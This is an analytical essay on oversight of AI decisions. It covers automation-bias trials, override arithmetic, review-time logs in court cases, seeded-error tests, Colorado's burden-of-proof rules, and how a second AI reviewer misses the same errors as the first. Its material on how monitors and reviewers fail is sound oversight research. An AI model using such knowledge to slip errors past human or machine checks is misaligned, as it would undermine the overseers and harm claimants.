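*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI system's help. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong, and only 12 changed from right to wrong. Most of these errors therefore came from difficult cases or a lack of skill rather than from automation bias, and telling the pathologists to be more sceptical of the machine would probably not have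 prevented them. Similarly, if a caseworker would herself have taken 400 metres as the claimant's current limit, opening the file would not have helped.

Experience gives some protection against bad advice, at least in some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, experience made no difference to the results.

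Training reviewers in AI does not seem to be enough to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with AI training who were free to ignore a language model's advice. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the flawed advice.

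### Explanations and citations

Another common remedy is to give reviewers an explanation of the machine's output so that they can spot its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations can even make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65 per cent of the time.

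The researchers also compared advice with and without a supporting citation. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34 per cent when it didn't. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35 per cent of the time when it had a supporting citation, down from 92 per cent. The questions may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that physicians treated a citation as a reason to agree without checking whether it settled the question.

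The benefit file poses the same danger, because the consultant's letter does contain Model A's figure of 400 metres. To catch the error, a caseworker has to ask how far the woman can walk now, not just check that the report quotes the letter accurately.

### The order of judgement, time and practice

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether a reviewer should see the machine's answer first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested physicians on published case reports about hormone disorders. The physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, but they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. They also sometimes rejected correct suggestions. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first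 opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved on conventional resources.

Despite these results, answering first is still useful because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. The heart-sound researchers used this record to tell that participants had abandoned correct answers. An agency could use it to send disagreements to somebody else. In the trial, participants had to settle disagreements themselves just after seeing the machine's answer, and they often switched to it.

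Time pressure is a less likely explanation for the heart-sound results, because participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. In many workplaces, though, it would make errors harder to catch. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops where people who knew the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, and concentrating on the AI's weaknesses works only if somebody has already found them.

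Short experiments cannot measure how much skill people lose after relying on a machine for years. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence of the risk. They suggest that making reviewers judge first may help preserve their skills, even though it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in the trial. Preserving skills is a plausible reason to require this, but a trial with 40 recordings cannot establish that it works.

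### Reviewers who ignored good advice

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports nearly the opposite of automation bias. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models' inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

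Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

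The professionals followed neither system much, and one no more than the other. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice.

The generic AI still influenced the professionals. Those working without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic one, which strongly favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Across thousands of choices, a slight shift towards the AI's advice changed who was likely to get the job or the loan, so the professionals lost most of the benefit of accurate advice and took on some of the AI's bias. Frequent disagreement with a machine therefore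 doesn't prove that a reviewer is correcting its errors.

The experiment tested two remedies. Warning people about the generic AI did not prevent discrimination. Removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender bias, which gives some support to Green's case for fixing systems before use. It did not reduce nationality bias, partly because the professionals' own preferences still affected their choices.

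In interviews, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends such guidance. It also recommends that organisations monitor the joint results of people and machines, and show decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment did not test these proposals.

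### The arithmetic of overriding

A reviewer can catch many errors and still make decisions worse overall. In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also wrongly overturns 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 correct decisions. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 895, so accuracy drops from 90 to 89.5 per cent.

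In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review improves accuracy only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

If the machine gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of those errors, *w* must be below about 4.4 per cent. This condition is harder to meet when the machine is better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. The next table keeps the same imaginary reviewer and changes only the machine.

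| Machine errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 70% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 98% | 93.9% |

A real reviewer might overturn fewer decisions after learning that the machine was very good, so the last row is not a forecast. But the heart-sound trial produced the same kind of result. Participants would have scored 90 per cent on the first ten recordings by accepting all the machine's advice, but they scored 81 per cent. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, notes that human involvement tends to lower accuracy in tasks where the AI exceeds human expertise.

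The calculation treats every error as equally bad, but an agency doesn't have to. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals of a disability benefit, the reviewer would have got 40 disabled people the money they were owed, but would also have approved payments to 45 people who did not qualify. Many people would consider that a good trade, even though accuracy fell.

It also assumes that the reviewer's disagreement overturns the machine's decision. Suppose instead that the reviewer can only refer a case to a colleague, who examines it from scratch. The reviewer would refer 85 of the 1,000 cases. If the colleague decided all 85 correctly, the 45 good decisions would stand, the 40 bad ones would be corrected, and accuracy would rise to 94 per cent. The colleague will not be perfect, but referring a correct decision mostly just wastes time, whereas overriding it gives somebody the wrong decision.

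### What a less accurate reviewer can add

Microsoft's diagnosis study of October 2026 is an extreme case of a machine outperforming its likely reviewers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, relays an important objection from TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams, and neither took part in the comparison.

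A physician who is right 36 per cent of the time could still be right in some cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the physician's errors are independent of the machine's. In 100 cases the machine makes 17 errors, and the physician would be right in about six of these. But the physician would also be wrong in about 53 of the 83 cases that the machine gets right. The six corrections are useful only if the physician can tell them apart from the 53 mistakes. In practice there would probably be fewer than six, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for the physician too.

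The two scores come from physicians and MAI-DxO working separately, so they do not show how well physicians would review MAI-DxO's work. Checking a proposed diagnosis may be easier than producing one. However, *AI Consilium* reports that in Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A less accurate reviewer can be much more useful if they have facts that the machine lacks, but physicians in the Microsoft benchmark cannot get such facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the procedure. The physician or the AI starts with a short summary and asks for more details, and a separate language model answers from the full case file. If either orders a test that is not in the file, this model makes up a plausible result. Physicians and machines can therefore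 obtain the same information, and no physician can notice that a patient winces when standing up or hear from his daughter that he has stopped taking his tablets.

The hiring and lending experiment was similar. By design, the AI received only characteristics that the professionals could also see. In interviews, the professionals said their advantage lay in judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

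Suppose the woman's file had contained only an old letter, from before her condition got worse, saying she could walk 400 metres. Model A, or even a more accurate model, would have read it correctly and still recommended refusing someone who qualifies. A caseworker who reads medical letters less well than Model A but telephones the woman could find out that she now manages 40 metres. The agency could also have a machine ask her, so a reviewer, human or machine, has this advantage only if it can collect new facts.

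### Laboratory tasks and real caseloads

These experiments show that reviewers can fail, and why, but are much less informative about how often reviewers fail at work. An error rate of 30 per cent, as in the later part of the mammography experiment, lets researchers observe many mistakes in an afternoon. A caseworker whose system is wrong once in 200 files might go weeks without seeing an error, and could become less watchful than any participant in a study. But if a real hospital's system suddenly got everything wrong, as in the heart-sound trial, complaints might alert the hospital within days.

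Participants in an experiment also have little to lose. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned about five euros each and didn't have to explain to a manager why they had overruled the computer. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers have found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who worries about this may defer to a recommendation they would have rejected in a laboratory. But a professional who knows that a patient could die may also take more care than a volunteer in an experiment.

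The machines in these studies are often older than the publication dates suggest. The heart-sound researchers recruited participants between October 2023 and May 2024. The Joint Research Centre's professionals made their choices in the summer of 2023, and the model they used was a simple one that displayed grades. Model A, by contrast, writes a fluent report with reasons and a source. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such writing makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

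Finally, an experimenter needs to know the right answer in advance, and an agency often does not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that where people disagree about what outcome is fair, as they may in hiring, it is hard to establish that automation bias distorted a decision. The misread letter would make a good test question, because the woman's current walking distance is not in dispute. The claimant who manages 70 metres on most days and 20 when her pain flares up would make a poor one, because the agency would have no agreed answer to check the decision against. If a caseworker agreed with Model A about her, the agency could not tell whether the caseworker had deferred to the machine or had thought about the case and reached the same view.

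## Can records show whether a person reviewed or only clicked?

When a caseworker agrees with Model A, the agency can check when she opened the file, how long it stayed open, what she typed and how often she disagrees with the model. It cannot observe whether she thought about the claim. Courts and regulators increasingly look at these kinds of records to tell whether a person reviewed a decision or only clicked to approve it.

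### Four seconds

A New Jersey case about a credit card debt depended on a computer log. Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, hired the law firm Pressler & Pressler to recover about $8,000 from Daniel Bock. Midland electronically sent the firm Bock's name, address, balance and similar details. Software and staff who were not lawyers checked for missing data, bankruptcy, a wrong address and an expired time limit for suing. They filled in a standard one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and added it to a queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer at the firm who approved New Jersey complaints.

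One of Gulko's two monitors showed the draft complaint, and the other showed a summary of the data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If the two matched and he saw no warning, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature. He usually went through 300 to 400 complaints a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. On 20 October 2011 he went through 673, including Bock's, which was open for four seconds. He approved 663 and rejected 10.

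Bock settled the debt claim for $3,000 but sued the law firm in federal court. American law forbids debt collectors to mislead people, and courts had already held that a collection letter signed by a lawyer is misleading if no lawyer was meaningfully involved in sending it. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) applied the same rule to complaints. He held that a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted or carefully reviewed it, and must have made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim. Gulko had done neither. The judge did not object to automated preparation and accepted that people could disagree about how much review is reasonable, but he found that a four-second scan was not enough.

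There was other evidence besides the four seconds. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint's first allegation was that Midland now owned the account. The firm pointed to its many earlier checks, but none covered either document. Gulko was therefore in much the same position as Model B when it received only Model A's report. He could confirm that the complaint matched the data, but he could not have learned whether Midland owned the debt, even in an hour with both monitors.

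McNulty added that the short time might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the documents' contents in some other way. The log was important because it ruled out any inquiry during those four seconds, and the firm had no evidence of one at any other time.

### What the ruling protects

The case went on for three more years without producing a more exact standard. On appeal, Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, sent it back to the lower court to decide whether Bock had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue in federal court. The appeal judges did not rule on what review requires, though the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, had argued to them that four seconds was not meaningful involvement. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had been harmed and restored the judgment awarding him $1,000.

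The law firm then asked the judge to reconsider and offered a report from a law professor who thought Gulko had met the ethical standards for signing a complaint. The judge refused because, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Court Rejects Debt Collector's Bid For Second Bite At The Apple* (2017), the issue was whether the firm had misrepresented to Bock how much review a lawyer had done. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) noted that nobody had yet settled what counts as meaningful involvement.

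The firm also argued that Bock did not deny owing the money and had been sued for the right amount. This argument failed because a complaint can be correct even if nobody reviewed it. But the ruling gives people less protection than it seems to, because Bock was entitled, McNulty wrote, "not to attorney review, but to truthful information" about whether it had occurred. If that were the only rule protecting the woman who was refused a disability benefit, the agency could comply by telling her that no one had read her file.

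### What the clock can rule out

Review time is most useful for showing that someone could not have read a file in the time recorded. If the consultant's letter and application form take at least two minutes to read, a caseworker who had the file open for ten seconds did not read them in that time. Having the file open for two minutes would not prove that she read them, because she might have spent some of that time on the telephone.

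Workload puts a cruder limit on review time. If Gulko had spent all of an eight-hour day on his 673 complaints, he could have averaged about 43 seconds on each. The log for Bock's file was far more damaging than that average. Caseload figures can also be too weak to show how a particular case was reviewed. McNulty mentions a Maryland judge who dismissed a similar claim against a lawyer with about 11,668 other collection cases because the claim lacked enough detail about how the firm reviewed them. The CFPB had better evidence when it took action against Pressler & Pressler itself, finding that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds, before suing.

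If the average time per decision is low enough, records can show that most decisions were not carefully reviewed, even if a few were. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims took about 100 hours, enough for careful five-minute reviews of only 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive procedures and took place after patients had been treated, so it did not stop anyone from getting care. That bears on how much harm an unread denial does, but it does not change how few claims the doctors could have carefully reviewed in that time.

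Less extreme review times are harder to interpret. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, *Harvard Law Review*, 2025), a study of electronic search warrants in Utah, reports that judges eventually approved about 98 per cent of the applications. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one in ten applications within a minute. Three minutes may be enough for a short application in a familiar form, but far too little for a long one about an unusual search. Judging a particular approval would therefore require comparing the review time with the application's length and difficulty.

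The benefit agency could record which documents the caseworker opened and how long she spent on the case. If she approved a refusal without opening the consultant's letter, that is strong evidence that she did not examine the merits, unless she had read a paper copy or dealt with the same claim the week before. But once caseworkers know the agency checks, they can open every attachment and wait without reading. Requiring a minimum time would do little to make careless caseworkers read, and it would slow down honest ones who have easy files.

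### The candidates at the bottom of the list

Overall figures can also mislead because reviewers may treat some cases much more carefully than others. The ICO found this when it examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools. These tools typically score each candidate for "fit", and a hiring manager uses the scores to choose who goes through to the next stage. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported human decisions. The ICO disagreed because it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

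The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates green, amber or red and lets the manager read their answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the same person, using the same screen, may have reviewed the green candidates properly. It also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

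Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each of 20 candidates the tool rated green and three seconds on each of 80 it rated red. The average is just over a minute, which might look acceptable for a short form. If the manager rejects eight of the green candidates and accepts none of the red ones, the manager has departed from the tool's recommendation in 8 per cent of cases, which suggests independent judgement. An employer would have to separate the figures by score, and by whether the manager helped or harmed the candidate, to notice that 80 people had no review.

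The same pattern would matter at the benefit agency if caseworkers checked Model A's recommended payments more carefully than its recommended refusals. An auditor worried about fraud might praise them for this, but the claimants who most needed someone to open their files would be the least likely to have that happen.

### Override rates

The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to calculate and very hard to interpret. With *e*, *c* and *w* standing, as before, for the machine's error rate, the share of errors corrected and the share of correct decisions overturned,

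override rate = *c* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*)

The agency knows the left side but usually none of the three quantities on the right, and very different combinations of those quantities can give the same total. In each of the following invented cases, the reviewer changes 20 decisions in 1,000.

| | Machine errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
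| Accurate machine, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Average machine, reviewer who changes decisions at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

All three have an override rate of 2 per cent. If an agency set its caseworkers a target of 5 per cent, the careful reviewer would have to overturn 30 correct decisions to meet it.

A reviewer may reject a case without using their own judgement. Gulko rejected ten complaints on the day he approved Bock's, about 1.5 per cent of those he handled. His job was to look for warnings that staff and software had already placed on the file, and he looked further only if something seemed unusual or incomplete. He could have rejected all ten by following those warnings, without judging whether anyone owed the money.

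An agency can learn more by having a second examiner decide a random sample of approved cases again, without seeing the first result. If the sample were large enough, this would distinguish the three reviewers in the table. The second examiner would find mistakes in none of the careful reviewer's approvals, about 18 per cent of the inattentive reviewer's, and 10 per cent of the random reviewer's. This check costs more than counting clicks, and the second examiner can be wrong too, but it measures how often approved decisions are wrong, which is what the agency cares about.

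Comparing caseworkers takes less work. If the agency assigns files at random and one caseworker overrides 6 per cent of thousands of recommendations while another overrides none, differences between their files are very unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison can't show which of them is right, but the agency can use it to decide whose files to sample first. The agency can also check override rates after a sudden change in the machine. If an update made Model A misread twice as many letters and nobody's override rate changed, the caseworkers were probably not reading the letters.

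### Written reasons

ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance for auditing AI systems, tells organisations to log each occasion when a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. It also asks them to log human review decisions more generally, including what the reviewer considered. An organisation that logged only overrides would make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. A caseworker who wanted to grant the woman's claim would have to write down reasons, but a caseworker in a hurry could accept the AI's refusal by clicking "approve".

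Requiring reasons for every decision removes that difference but encourages copying. A caseworker can paste in Model A's reasons, or ask another language model to rephrase them so that a supervisor who searches for identical wording finds no match.

A reviewer's reasons are better evidence of review when they contain something the reviewer could not have got from the machine's output. The agency could ask the caseworker to record how far the claimant can walk now, when the doctor measured it and which sentence in the letter supports the figure. A caseworker who had only Model A's one-line summary could not answer the last two questions without opening the letter. She might still misread the sentence, as Model A did, but anyone who checked the entry could see the mistake because the sentence she copied would contain both 400 and 40.

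This works less well for the claimant whose pain flares up. No single sentence in her file settles her claim, and a caseworker could quote the file accurately without considering how the rule should apply to someone whose condition varies. A form with space for only one distance might even discourage the caseworker from considering that question.

### An answer recorded first

The agency could also hide Model A's recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own answer. The heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect better final decisions from this alone. But if the system saves her first answer so that it can't be edited later, the agency can count how often she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction.

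A caseworker can still enter a first answer without reading the claim. If Model A refuses 70 per cent of claims and she enters "refuse" every time, her first answers will match the model's 70 per cent of the time. If she then switches whenever the two differ, all her final answers will match, and her record would resemble that of a diligent caseworker who often deferred to the model.

A more specific question makes guessing harder. "Pay or refuse" has only two possible answers, but a caseworker who has not read the letter is unlikely to guess 40 metres. If she enters 40 and Model A then displays 400, the conflict is also easier to resolve than a disagreement about the outcome, because she can reread the sentence both figures came from. The agency would have to make sure nothing else on the screen revealed the answer. A file labelled "likely refusal", or a queue sorted by Model A's score,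 would reveal the recommendation before she began.

### Seeded errors

Unlike these records, seeded errors directly measure whether a reviewer would catch a mistake, because the agency knows which cases are wrong. The agency could take a genuine letter with a current limit of 40 metres, attach a false report giving 400, put it in the caseworker's queue and see whether she approves the refusal. Anthropic used this method when it replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a dangerous command. The ICO's audit guidance suggests a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

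The agency must also include correct cases, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Only her rejections of sound recommendations would show that she wasn't reviewing them. The agency must also keep the false decisions from reaching anyone, which is easy with an invented claimant but riskier with an altered copy of a real claim.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Few caseworkers could take a test that large every month without it taking up a noticeable part of their working time. An agency might therefore have a reliable figure for a whole office long before it had enough results to fairly criticise one employee.

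The result also depends on which errors testers plant and how often. If they plant missing signatures and impossible dates, caseworkers may catch nearly all of them and still miss letters that mention both past and present abilities. The most realistic planted errors are copies of Model A's own mistakes, but the agency can copy only mistakes that somebody has already found. If testers plant errors far more often than Model A makes them, caseworkers may become more watchful than usual, and the test would overstate their normal catch rate.

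Even a good score doesn't show whether the reviewer examined a particular claim. A caseworker who catches 90 per cent of seeded errors may have clicked through the woman's file at the end of a long afternoon. To find out, the agency has to check the log, the documents opened and anything the caseworker wrote. A complete log for the woman's claim would show that somebody had examined it, but not that the office's reviewers usually notice errors. An agency needs both kinds of record because a claimant will ask about her own case, and anyone deciding whether to keep Model A will ask about all cases.

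### Colorado's presumption

Records often leave it unclear whether a machine influenced a decision, so it matters who loses when the records are unclear. Colorado has decided that the business that used the machine should normally lose. Its new law on automated decisions applies in full to technology that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision (Colorado General Assembly). The law covers job applicants, among others, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces an earlier state AI law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

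Under rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, an employer that claims a manager saw a candidate's score but decided independently has to prove it. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision, which presumes that an output materially influenced the decision if the output is a rank, score, classification, recommendation or similar result about a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

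The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review or analysis of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT means automated decision-making technology)
- enough time to carry out that review
- the authority and the subject-matter expertise to do so
- a decision that was not consistent with the output

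In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Like California's definition, the first item requires the person to look beyond the machine's output, so careful study of Model A's report alone would not satisfy it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an earlier draft published in August, was more direct and listed as a factor whether the decision-maker "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output".

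Evidence of disagreement has the same weakness as an override rate. A manager who hires the candidate with the lowest score has probably not just followed the machine. But a manager who agrees with the machine may have reviewed the case just as carefully, and an employer could improve its record by encouraging a few disagreements. The August draft used this evidence differently, since the presumption arose only if the output was consistent with the decision. That draft also offered two versions of the test for material influence, and Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that one would be noticeably easier for businesses to satisfy.

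Business groups objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the October draft went beyond the statute in several places and asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. He also complained that the state had not calculated what compliance would cost. The presumption does add a cost, since even an employer that reviews candidates properly must now keep proof of it. But without it, the state would have to establish what a manager was thinking from records that only the employer would have, if it created them at all. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put the same burden of proof on Uber for much the same reason.

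If an employer cannot rebut the presumption, its tool falls under the law's duties, but the employer has not necessarily discriminated against anyone or made a bad decision. Staney reports that a rejected candidate must then receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a person to review the decision. The employer has 45 days to complete that review, and AI "may not assist" in it. This rule is stricter than the test for the original decision, in which the manager may use the score as long as there is evidence of other work.

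Nobody has tested these rules yet. They were still not final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, after giving a business 60 days to fix a violation, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Many employers would struggle to produce the evidence today. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision about a candidate, although employers did track how quickly recruiters worked.

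## Does a second machine miss the same errors as the first?

If the agency replaces the caseworker with Model B, it no longer has to prove that a person was paying attention, but it does have to find out whether B misses the errors that Model A makes. Files that are hard for A may also be hard for B, so B may miss more of A's errors than its test results suggest. Suppose A gets about 6 per cent of reports wrong and B misses 14 per cent of errors in tests. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 0.8 per cent of reports will contain undetected errors, but the true figure could easily be more than twice that.

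### Why hard cases matter

The formula that Ghanem applied to AI reviewers comes from research on software reliability in the 1980s, and it takes only a few steps to derive. With *b* and *t* standing, as before, for the chance that A gets a file wrong and the chance that B misses the error, the share of all files with an escaped error is the average of their product, E[*b* × *t*]. The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

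Cov(*b*, *t*) = E[*b* × *t*] − E[*b*] × E[*t*]

Rearranging this gives Ghanem's formula, in which the share of escaped errors is E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

Anyone who multiplies the two average rates assumes that the covariance is zero, which is true if B is equally likely to miss an error in every file.

In the earlier example of positive covariance, all the failures fell on one kind of letter. In a less extreme case, letters that mention both past and present abilities are hard and all other files are fairly easy.

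| | Hard files | Other files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that A's report is wrong | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Chance that B misses an error | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong reports | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| Escaped errors | 200 | 18 | 218 |

Multiplying the averages predicts about 81 escaped errors, but 218 escape, and 200 of those are in the hard files.

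This can happen even if A and B have different developers, training data and instructions. Among the hard files, B misses half of A's errors, just as it would miss half of anyone else's. The two systems fail together only because the same letters are hard for both.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, analysed this effect in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. If all the teams work in the same way, they have the same chance of failing on a given input. The covariance then equals the variance of that chance across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. When inputs do vary in difficulty, even teams that never speak to each other will fail together more often than if their failures were statistically independent. Littlewood, Popov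 and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on the subject use "independent" loosely. People often mean that the teams worked apart, which does not make their failures statistically independent.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem measures the overlap with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the number of errors that escape divided by the number expected to escape if the two machines missed errors independently. In the example, the ratio is 218 divided by 81, or about 2.7. The agency cannot calculate it from its ordinary records, because nobody noticed the errors that escaped.

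It can estimate the ratio by running Ghanem's seeded-error test on files whose correct answers it already knows. In the example, B misses 218 of A's 580 errors (37.6 per cent) and 14 per cent of seeded errors spread evenly across the files. Dividing 37.6 by 14 again gives a ratio of 2.7.

The estimate depends heavily on which files the testers seeded with errors. If they seeded only easy files, B would miss 10 per cent of the errors and the ratio would be 3.8. If they seeded only hard files, B would miss 50 per cent and the ratio would be 0.75, which would make B look better than independent.

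Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error. In the example, the ratio is 1 among the hard files and 1 among the others, so the overlap comes entirely from shared difficulty, and the agency could respond by sending the hard files to somebody else. If the ratio were well above 1 among the hard files alone, A and B would probably share something more specific, such as a tendency to treat the first number in a sentence as the current one.

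A reviewer that missed half of all errors in every kind of file would have a perfect ratio of 1 but would still be worse than B, because it would miss 290 of A's errors. The agency should therefore care most about how many of A's errors a reviewer misses. The ratio is useful because it shows how much the agency would misjudge that number if it tested the reviewer on other errors.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

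Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the classic test of whether people who work separately make errors independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether a missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

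The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that the researchers' statistics imply for independent programs. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Having the programs written at two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

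Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Typing slips in formulas also caused failures, but each slip appeared in only one program.

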